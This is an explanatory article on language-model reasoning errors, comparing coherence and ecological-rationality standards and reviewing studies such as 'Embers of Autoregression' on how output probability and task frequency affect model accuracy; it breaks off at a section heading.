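# Language-model reasoning errors: judged by coherence or by fit to the environment

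## Two standards of good reasoning, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, how a text will continue. People use these models to answer questions, write software and weigh decisions. Many of the models' reasoning errors are systematic, meaning they recur with certain kinds of question and skew the answer in a predictable direction. Some result from the statistics of the model's training text. Others resemble cognitive biases, the systematic departures from a norm of reasoning that psychologists have catalogued in people since the 1970s.

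Researchers who study human judgment disagree about what makes reasoning good. Some judge it by coherence, meaning whether a person's beliefs and choices fit together as logic, probability theory and the rules of consistent choice require. Others judge a way of reasoning by whether it succeeds in the environment where someone uses it. The same answer can be a mistake by one standard and sensible by the other. Researchers who test language models have inherited this dispute, along with many of the test questions.

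### Coherence

A coherence norm is a rule about how judgments or choices relate to one another. Transitivity is an example from choice: someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. For probabilities the simplest example is the conjunction rule:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

A and B together cannot be more probable than B alone, because every situation in which both are true is a situation in which B is true. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing the actual probabilities, so it can be used for one-off questions, such as whether a particular stranger works in a bank, where there is no correct figure to look up but two estimates can still contradict each other.

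The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break the conjunction rule. In their best-known test, the Linda problem, participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people answer by resemblance, since the description sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller. Judging by resemblance is a heuristic, a simple strategy that ignores part of the available information, in this case that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

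The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked 119 others to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which makes that reading less plausible, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When the plain statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still judged the conjunction more likely. In another group, 56% chose the conjunction when asked which statement they would bet on to win $10. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on the rating scale, but 36% still made the error.

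The classic argument against breaking such a rule is that it exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss however events turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone believes a claim to degree 0.51 and also believes its negation to degree 0.51. Suppose this person will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02, but exactly one of them pays $1, so the person loses two cents either way.

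The same trade works in the Linda problem. Someone who values the "feminist bank teller" ticket at 30 cents and the "bank teller" ticket at 20 will buy the first and sell the second at those prices, which leaves them 10 cents down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, they collect a dollar on the first ticket and pay out a dollar on the second. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they pay out a dollar and collect nothing.

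The Dutch book theorem states that such a set of bets exists for any prices that violate the axioms of probability. A converse theorem shows that prices obeying the axioms are safe from it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called beliefs "coherent" when no one can make a Dutch book against them. The argument is weak as practical advice, because a person can refuse to bet or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit the prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that incoherent prices that allow a sure loss allow a sure gain if the bets run the other way. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. On that view, the two-cent loss only shows that the person has put two values on the same thing.

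### Correspondence and ecological rationality

Beliefs can be coherent and wrong. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails satisfies every axiom. Someone who gives each side 51% does not, yet is within one percentage point of the truth on both. Correspondence is the name for what the second person has more of: how well judgments match the facts, whatever their relation to one another. (By standard measures of accuracy there is always some coherent set of estimates that beats an incoherent one, here 50% and 50%, but the proof does not make every coherent set accurate.)

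It is unclear how closely coherence and accuracy go together in practice. *How generalizable is good judgment?* reports that superforecasters, people selected for the accuracy of their predictions, tied with or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence. But in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2019) cites a study of 133 economists' beliefs about prostate cancer screening, in which the correlation between coherence and accuracy was zero or slightly negative. A person can be perfectly consistent without having learned any medicine, which may fully explain the second result.

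Gigerenzer's own standard is ecological rationality. He calls a heuristic ecologically rational "to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment". A strategy's ecological fit is how well it matches the statistical structure of a stated environment. This standard is broader than correspondence because success can include speed and using little information as well as accuracy. Dekker and Remic (2018), in *Two types of ecological rationality*, emphasize getting a task done over forming a true picture of the surroundings. They also warn that the economist Vernon Smith used the same term for a different idea, a property of markets and institutions.

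Kahneman and Tversky's "heuristics and biases" programme and Gigerenzer's have been in dispute since the 1990s, and philosophers named the dispute the rationality wars. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recounts its history as a participant. In this account, the axioms of rational choice apply only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where a person knows every possible state and consequence, as in a lottery. Savage thought that even planning a picnic fell outside a small world. Gigerenzer also objects to the Linda question, because "probable", said of a single person, can mean "plausible" in ordinary English. When people are asked instead how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error largely disappears.

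Kahneman and Tversky had also seen this effect of frequencies, and attributed it to wording that makes it easy to see one group inside the other. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that mild incentives reduced violations and that letting participants consult one another reduced them dramatically. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on the wording and the setting. The explanation based on the meaning of "probable" covers only some of the evidence, because the $10 betting version did not contain the word and more than half of the participants still chose the bet that could not be the better one.

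### The recognition heuristic

The ecological programme includes positive claims as well as objections to other people's experiments. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that ignoring information can make judgments more accurate. The simplest demonstration is the recognition heuristic, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) describe in *Models of Ecological Rationality*. Someone using it to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants, for example, chooses the city whose name they recognise if they recognise only one.

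The rule works where ignorance is systematic. Large cities appear in the newspapers more often than small ones, so people are more likely to have heard of them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure how well recognition predicts size by the recognition validity, α. This is the share of pairs with one recognised and one unrecognised city in which the recognised city is larger. The knowledge validity, β, is the chance of a right answer when a person recognises both cities and must rely on other knowledge.

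Suppose a test covers all pairs of the 100 largest German cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. One person recognises 50 of the cities and guesses when both names are unfamiliar.

| Cities recognised in the pair | Number of pairs | Chance of a right answer | Expected right answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 0.5 | 612.5 |
| Both | 1,225 | 0.6 | 735 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | | 3,347.5 |

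That is a score of 67.6%. Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use the heuristic, answers every question from further knowledge, and scores 60%. In general, a person who recognises n of N cities can expect the following proportion of right answers:

$$f(n) = 2\,\frac{n}{N}\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{N-n}{N}\,\frac{N-n-1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \;+\; \frac{n}{N}\,\frac{n-1}{N-1}\,\beta$$

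Goldstein and Gigerenzer use the term "less-is-more effect" for cases where someone who recognises fewer objects scores higher than someone who recognises them all. If α and β stay constant as n changes, the effect occurs whenever α is greater than β. This is because forgetting one city changes the expert's accuracy on the 99 pairs containing it from β to α, which changes the overall score by 2(α − β)/N. With the numbers above, the score rises from 60% to 60.4%.

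The constancy is a substantive assumption, because both validities usually change as a person learns new names. Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, asks how often the effect occurs outside this idealised case. To allow for changing validities, Goldstein and Gigerenzer simulated learning the names of 83 German cities in order of their familiarity to students in Chicago. Accuracy still rose and then fell. Adding facts about the cities flattened the curve, but even with nine predictive facts about every city, complete knowledge gave lower accuracy than some states of partial ignorance. People also seem to choose in line with the heuristic. In a test with 22 students, on average 90% of the choices to which it applied agreed with it.

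This result is consistent with the laws of probability. The expert has lost a useful cue, and if she could remember which names she knew before she began to study, she could combine that cue with her other knowledge. The example refutes the assumption that a strategy using less information must do worse in practice. It also shows how much a strategy's success depends on the environment. If a country's newspapers wrote about towns at random, α would be 0.5 and the same heuristic would do no better than guessing.

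### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first and longest phase. Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to reduce a penalty. For a text of T tokens the average penalty is:

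$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model that gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69 at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. The expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal each continuation's frequency in text of that kind. Truth and consistency affect the penalty only to the extent that the text is true and consistent. The next-token probabilities always sum to one, so the model is coherent by construction in that narrow sense. But when someone asks a model how likely it is that Linda is a bank teller, the model writes the number as text, and the formula does not ensure that two such numbers are consistent with each other.

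A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a practical guide to the later phases of training, explains that a base model continues a text rather than answering its user. Given an exam question, it may well produce another exam question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of its own answers, each labeled with the one people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as arithmetic or coding, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

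Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of one such process. Their base model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then from another 100 billion selected for subjects such as mathematics and code. Training the larger base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. They built two kinds of assistant on this base. "Instruct" models answer directly, while "Think" models are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On a 2025 mathematics contest, the largest Think model scored 78.1%, against 0.9% for an Instruct model of the same size from the previous generation. The pretraining text had also changed between generations, so the reasoning steps don't explain the whole gap.

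The phases overlap. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning among the 100 billion selected tokens of base training, before post-training began. A reasoning model also doesn't have to reason at length every time. *Apertus 1.5 (2026)* describes training another open model on a mixture of prompts with thinking switched on and off, because constant thinking produced overlong text and slowed training. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert assessment.

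### An environment made of text

The environment for the recognition heuristic was easy to identify. It consisted of German cities and the newspapers through which people hear of them. A model pretrained on text alone learns from the newspapers but has no direct contact with the cities. Text does preserve much information about the world. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning (2025)* relies on this, using language models to generate tasks with the natural statistics of human environments and then comparing people's behaviour with ideal inference on those tasks. But text also preserves people's mistakes, and a model can fit the text closely by repeating a common one.

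Judging a model by ecological fit requires choosing a reference environment against which to measure the fit. It could be the training text, the rewards of post-training, or the conditions in which people use the model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models (2026)* notes that models now write some of the material from which later models learn, so even the training text keeps changing. Coherence norms require no such choice, because rules such as the conjunction rule are the same in every environment. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish a model that knows the world from one that is merely consistent.

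## Errors explained by next-word prediction

If the training text is the reference environment, we can predict particular errors before seeing them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a language model would do worse on a question whose right answer is an unusual piece of text, even if a simple procedure leads to that answer every time. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) They tested the prediction on the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Far more capable models have since replaced both, so the scores below are out of date. The reasoning applies to any model that learns from text, and later work has both supported and complicated it.

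### The teleological approach

McCoy and colleagues predict which tasks will be easy or hard for a language model by first working out what problem the model was trained to solve. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, a goal. Biologists often explain an animal's abilities in a similar way, by the problems its ancestors had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food. Evolutionary history can also explain weaknesses, such as backache in people, who walk on two legs with a mammalian body plan that evolved for walking on four.

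This explanation of errors follows the psychologist John Anderson, who listed three factors: a system's goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and its computational limitations. For a language model, the goal is its training task, next-word prediction. The environment is the training text, which comes mostly from the internet and includes computer code. The limitations come from the architecture, a type of neural network called a transformer. Neural networks learn statistical patterns from examples, so a network trained on this task and text learns the statistics of the text's word sequences.

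McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis because pretraining took much longer and so, they conjectured, did more to shape a model. That was a reasonable assumption to start from in 2023, but it is less safe now that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training.

The approach can reveal weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. To test whether a model can decode a cipher, someone would probably encode newspaper sentences and count how many the model decodes correctly. Newspapers contain very few improbable sentences, so a model that fails only on those would pass the test.

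### How likely text displaces the right answer

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of one turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". People in online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Decoding is mechanical, and every message has exactly one right answer.

A model that predicts text should give the output that is most probable given the input. Bayes' rule breaks this probability into parts:

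$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate output, so it does not affect which one is most probable. The most probable output is therefore the one that maximises P(input | output) P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, is how probable this coded message would be if the candidate were the original sentence. The second factor, the prior, is how probable the candidate is as a piece of text, apart from the question asked. McCoy and colleagues call this the output probability.

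The prior should make no difference when decoding a cipher, because the true likelihood is zero for every sentence except the right one, and zero multiplied by any prior is zero. But a neural network has to estimate the likelihood from examples, and its estimates are rarely exactly zero. When a wrong sentence has an estimated likelihood above zero, how common that sentence is can affect the answer.

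One of the test messages decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 answered with "own" in place of "owl". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has learned the cipher fairly well, so that the coded letters favour "owl" by 20 to 1. Suppose also that the sentence ending in "own" is 100 times commoner as text. Then:

$$\frac{P(\text{own}\mid\text{input})}{P(\text{owl}\mid\text{input})} = \frac{1}{20}\times\frac{100}{1} = 5$$

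Suppose a model is decoding a cipher, and the wrong sentence is 100 times as probable as the right one before the letters are taken into account. If the letters favor the right sentence by 20 to 1, the wrong sentence is still favored by 5 to 1. If more practice with the cipher raised the evidence from the letters to 1,000 to 1, the right sentence would be favored by 10 to 1. A model should therefore make fewer errors as it gets better at the task, and the last errors to disappear should be those where the wrong answer is much more natural text than the right one.

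The same reasoning predicts an effect of task frequency, which is how often a kind of task appears in the training text. A model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate the likelihood less accurately, so it should do worse on a rare task than on a common one, even when the rare task is no more complex.

McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a language model has to solve, and expect its behaviour to look like that of a system that computes a likelihood and a prior and multiplies them. They don't claim that the model literally does this. Their account is at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level of analysis, which covers the problem and its ideal solution. His algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate the solution, and his implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues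 (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend using all three for language models, with artificial neurons and their connections at the implementation level.

At that lowest level, something like a prior does exist. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the last step of a prediction, in which a model converts its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a probability for each token. In four families of open models, with between 0.4 billion and 405 billion parameters, they found a single direction in the space of internal states that encodes how often each token occurs in text. Separating this direction from the rest of the state gives:

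$$P(w\mid\text{context}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{text}}(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w)$$

Here w is a token, P_text(w) is its overall frequency, and L(w) is the support it gets from the context. The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. At λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and at λ = 0 frequency has no effect. Liu and colleagues measured λ and found that it fell as a passage supplied more information.

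λ stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the words of the passage, so it falls because of the passage's information rather than its length. Larger models generally had a lower λ, and reasoning models had a lower λ than the base models they came from. Artificially reducing λ improved one small model's score on school mathematics problems, and increasing it made the score worse.

The frequency of single tokens is a much cruder prior than the probability of a whole sentence, so this finding supports the general picture more than it supports the cipher calculation. It also suggests a second way for models to improve, which is to give the prior less weight. If the sentence probabilities in the example were raised to the power of one half, the 100 to 1 advantage of "own" would shrink to 10 to 1, and "owl" would win by 2 to 1 even if the model were no better at decoding the cipher.

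### The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues used eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and reversing the order of words. Most of them can be solved by a simple procedure that works equally well on any input. The tasks also had to be hard enough to produce errors, because if a model gets everything right, its results don't show which items are harder.

To vary output probability, they made three matched sets of 100 sentences. The first came from Global Voices, an online news service. For the second, they used another language model to replace some words with improbable but grammatical ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. For the third, they shuffled the words within each sentence of the second set, leaving the first and last in place. A question about building a bridge became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" in the second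 set and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" in the third. When encoded in rot-13, the three sets were about equally improbable as inputs, so input probability could not easily explain a difference in decoding accuracy.

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, which could make tasks that involve letters harder. When McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 single-token words, however, GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. Using a word's spelling within another task may still be harder than reciting it, so tokenization could have lowered the scores overall, but it is a poor explanation for the gaps between sentence sets with matched token lengths.

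The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. The first five rows vary output probability, and the last four vary task frequency.

| Task | Likelier condition | Accuracy | Less likely condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Decode rot-13 | News sentences | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | News sentences | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | News sentences | 83% | Shuffled words | 28% |
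| Swap each article with the word before it | News sentences | 83% | Shuffled words | 2% |
| Form an acronym | Common word | 76% | Rare word | 67% |
| Turn English into Pig Latin | Commonest variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Join one letter from each word | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Similar formula with no common use | 0% |

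The largest performance gap attributed to output probability is in article swapping, but that is also where the cause is least clear. The task's input and output share nearly all their words, so the main analysis could not separate the effect of input probability from that of output probability, although follow-up experiments pointed to the output.

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so that "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its variants differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel, so "and" might become "andway" or "andhay". In a large collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found 68 cases of the "-way" variant and eight of the "-hay" variant. GPT-4 was more accurate on more common variants, even though the prompt always specified the variant and gave an example.

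GPT-4's results on different shift ciphers are even harder to reconcile with a general decoding procedure. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three would expect to manage a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all other shifts.

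When GPT-4 failed on rare shifts, it often produced famous quotations. Given a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of ten, it returned the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Bayes' rule explains these errors. When the letters provide very little usable evidence, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior, which is high for famous lines because they are very common in text.

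### Why the input matters less

Input probability is how likely the material in the question is as a piece of text. It should matter less often than output probability, which has an effect whenever the model is unsure of the answer, as it is most of the time. Input probability matters only when the model needs to have encountered that particular input before. This should happen only occasionally, because neural networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble old ones.

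McCoy and colleagues found roughly this. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of news sentences in rot-13, and 11% of shuffled ones. Input probability had no statistically significant effect on its accuracy at reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. The effects on counting were small and inconsistent. GPT-4 counted emojis slightly more accurately than letters, although letters are much more common.

Rot-13 also makes it possible to compare the effects of an unlikely input and an unlikely output. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 twice returns the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Encoding turns ordinary English into gibberish, and decoding does the reverse. GPT-4 got 51% of news sentences right when decoding but only 21% when encoding, which suggests that an unlikely output is the bigger obstacle. Reversing the order of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4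 scored 97% when the output was a normal sentence and 86% when it was a reversed one.

The theory also implies that input probability should have a large effect when the answer can't be worked out from the question. For example, a model can't infer a person's birthday from their name, so it must have learned the date. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often in web text and 23% of those mentioned least often.

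### Harder, not impossible

McCoy and colleagues argue only that some tasks and examples are harder than others for a language model, and they explicitly don't claim that models can't do the harder ones. They mostly asked models for answers without working, because a fair comparison only requires treating both conditions alike. When they asked for step-by-step working on the ciphers, decoding accuracy rose substantially, but common shifts and likely sentences remained easier. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task but showed the same pattern.

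GPT-4's own ratings did not reflect how hard the questions were for it. In a small test using the chat version, the researchers collected 15 wrong answers on counting, article swapping and a rare cipher. After each wrong answer, they asked GPT-4 to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five tasks and five models, output probability had a significant effect in all but two cases. The exceptions were Gemini on ciphers, where it got nothing right in any condition, and Claude 3 on acronyms. Claude 3 decoded some rare cipher shifts well, which suggests it had learned a more general procedure, though its accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was less sensitive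 to probability but still affected by it, according to a follow-up quoted in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024).

More recent models make related errors on everyday questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the many texts that associate short distances with walking. They wrote 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, using GPT to generate the scenarios, and measured error rates of 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Because the questions were designed to mislead, these rates don't show how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

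Hu and colleagues' mathematical argument for this is weaker than their experiment. They prove that the more common association wins, but they assume that the rest of the prompt favours neither of the two competing cues. Under Bayes' rule, this makes the likelihood ratio 1, so the prior alone determines the result. They accept that the assumption fails when both cues have often appeared together in a model's training text and the model has learned how they interact. The misleading cues came from a database of human word associations, not from counts of training text, so the role of frequency in these errors remains an inference.

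*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. On counting questions, the models often gave the correct answer a probability near zero. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, the probability of the correct answer rose dramatically for these pictures and hardly changed for realistic ones. We would expect this if the examples led the models to give the picture more weight relative to their prior from training.

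However, a task can be hard even when the right answer is likely. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled 3,543 stock phrases of four characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and asked twelve models to restore the order. Every right answer was a conventional expression, yet no model restored more than about 31% of them without written reasoning. Asking for reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%, but lowered the score of one small model. These results show that output probability is only one source of difficulty, and sometimes not the main one. They don't contradict the claim that models do better on likely answers than on unlikely ones, because the test included no rare phrases for comparison.

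### Predictions and afterthoughts

Teleological explanations have a poor reputation in some parts of biology. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised evolutionary biologists for assuming that every trait is an adaptation and then inventing a story about its purpose. A sceptic could make the same complaint about attributing GPT-4's failure at a cipher to the rarity of ciphers in the training text, since a success could have been attributed to the forums where people use them. McCoy and colleagues cite Gould and Lewontin's paper and accept that their own approach can mislead, so they insist on testing its predictions.

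Some of those predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. The "owl" sentence belongs to a set in which the researchers changed one word of a natural sentence to a similar but implausible one. The theory predicts that models will wrongly answer with the original sentence. Both models gave the original more often than the correct decoding. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons" as one about names that were "changed". An explanation based only on the difficulty of ciphers would predict errors, but not that they would often reproduce the original sentence.

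Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, which may explain why GPT-4 has trouble with reverse alphabetical order. Another possible explanation is that reversing an order is hard. Sorting numbers helps separate the two, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. If frequency is responsible, direction should make little difference for numbers. GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

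GPT-4 counted words less accurately in long lists than in short ones, but its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). In the letter-counting version, Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

Next-word prediction explains other results less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of forums and explanatory articles. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and OpenAI has not published the training text needed to test it. Some of GPT-4's decodings also contained words such as "decryption" where the answer was "decision". "Decryption"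 is the rarer word, so output probability can't explain the error. The researchers attribute it to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers.

The 2023 paper lists eleven effects of next-word prediction, and some are too broad to test in this way. One is sensitivity to wording. The paper gives as an example that both models applied a formula more accurately when the prompt began with a sentence that added no information. Nearly any unexplained change in accuracy could be counted as sensitivity to wording, so this result adds little support for the theory. The evidence is much better for output probability and task frequency, where the theory predicted the direction of the effect and the experiments controlled for obvious alternative explanations.

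Next-word prediction may not be the specific cause of these errors. McCoy and colleagues note in the journal version that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on tasks it has seen more often. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing models trained on different tasks.

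### Explaining an error without judging it

Ku and colleagues place two kinds of research at Marr's computational level. One predicts behaviour from the training objective, as the teleological approach does. The other compares behaviour with an ideal solution, for instance by checking whether a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to one. A model could behave exactly as expected from its training objective and still fail that check. The first kind of research explains the failure but doesn't settle whether it is irrational.

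"Own" is the wrong decoding of "owl", but the reasoning that produced it is disputed. Every step of the 5 to 1 calculation obeys the laws of probability, and a coherent reasoner with the same weak evidence and the same prior would also answer "own". Similarly, many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would make some of the same substitutions in the cipher task, but they did not test anyone.

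A language model's habit of replacing improbable words with probable ones can also be useful. In ordinary text, "a bridge of their owl" almost certainly contains a misprint, and most readers would want the model to change "owl" to "own". The same change is an error when the model is asked to decode a cipher exactly and the message says "owl". The habit therefore fits the training text well but fits a request for exact decoding badly. It comes from next-word prediction in both cases, so its origin can't determine which of the two it should be judged against.

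One can also argue that the cipher error is incoherent, because the prompt states the rule and the rule allows only one answer. Treating the letters as weak evidence makes sense only for a reasoner who can't apply the rule reliably. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour on a given occasion. Ku and colleagues warn that a model's failure may reflect the wording of a question more than a lack of ability.

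In 2,925 questions, Hu and colleagues described a scientist in terms that fitted two candidates, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many of the errors, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts on their own. Frequent associations in the training text may explain why the model chose that name, but its answers still contradict one another, and one can see the contradiction without knowing anything about that text.

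## The case for judging models by coherence

The case for judging models by coherence starts with contradictions like those in the scientist questions. Contradictory preferences can cost money, and testers can find contradictions even when nobody knows the right answer.

### Money pumps

A Dutch book exploits incoherent beliefs. The equivalent for preferences is a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for a thing they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a new professor in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

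| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---:|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title is worth more than $500, but prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. Each preference makes sense by itself, but together they form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

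The professor starts with contract A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20, and the professor accepts. The professor then accepts B in exchange for C and another $20, and finally A in exchange for B and another $20. The professor now has contract A again but $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

This version works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. A professor who knew all three offers in advance could reason backwards. They would pay to swap B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A, which they like less than C. They would therefore stop at C, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to their first one.

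*Money-Pump Arguments* answers this with a different set of offers, the Upfront Money Pump. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20 and end the discussion. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if the professor refuses again, to swap A for C. The professor foresees taking C at the last offer, so the second offer is effectively a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. If the professor values A over B by more than $20, they pay to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

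Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that people can avoid exploitation without giving up their cyclic preferences, and that a newer version of the money pump doesn't solve this problem for the argument. As with the Dutch book, the loss may matter mainly as a sign of a fault in the preferences. The fault can also waste money without an exploiter. According to *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), a money pump in a consumer's purchases is a sign of inefficient spending.

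For language models, even the simple version is a practical risk. A model that buys things for its user and handles each offer in a new conversation has no record of the last offer and no information about the next. A seller with access to the same model could look for a cycle beforehand by asking it thousands of questions. A trader who controls the wording can exploit a model even without a cycle. If the model values the same item at $60 under one description and $30 under another, the trader can sell it to the model for $60 and buy it back for $30.

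### Marking without an answer key

People ask models whether to have an operation, what a company will be worth and how a court is likely to rule. Often nobody can tell at the time whether the answer is right, but a tester can ask the question in two ways that should get the same answer. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Checking for conflicts also works for probability estimates that must add up to a fixed total, and for supervising models on work that people can't check.

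The case for coherence is clearest in medicine. Suppose two patients have the same condition and the same wishes, but one referral letter gives an operation's survival rate as 90% and the other gives its death rate as 10%. If a model recommends the operation to only one of them, its advice depends on the wording of the letter. Matching the patterns in its training text would not justify the difference. The same applies to two borrowers or two defendants whose cases are the same but described differently.

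*Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues) cites a medical benchmark, BiasMedQA, on which cognitive biases lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 26% in GPT-4 and other models of its time. The benchmark has an answer key, and the models' inconsistency came with a loss of accuracy. But a model that gave two similar patients the same bad advice would pass a coherence test.

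### The first tests

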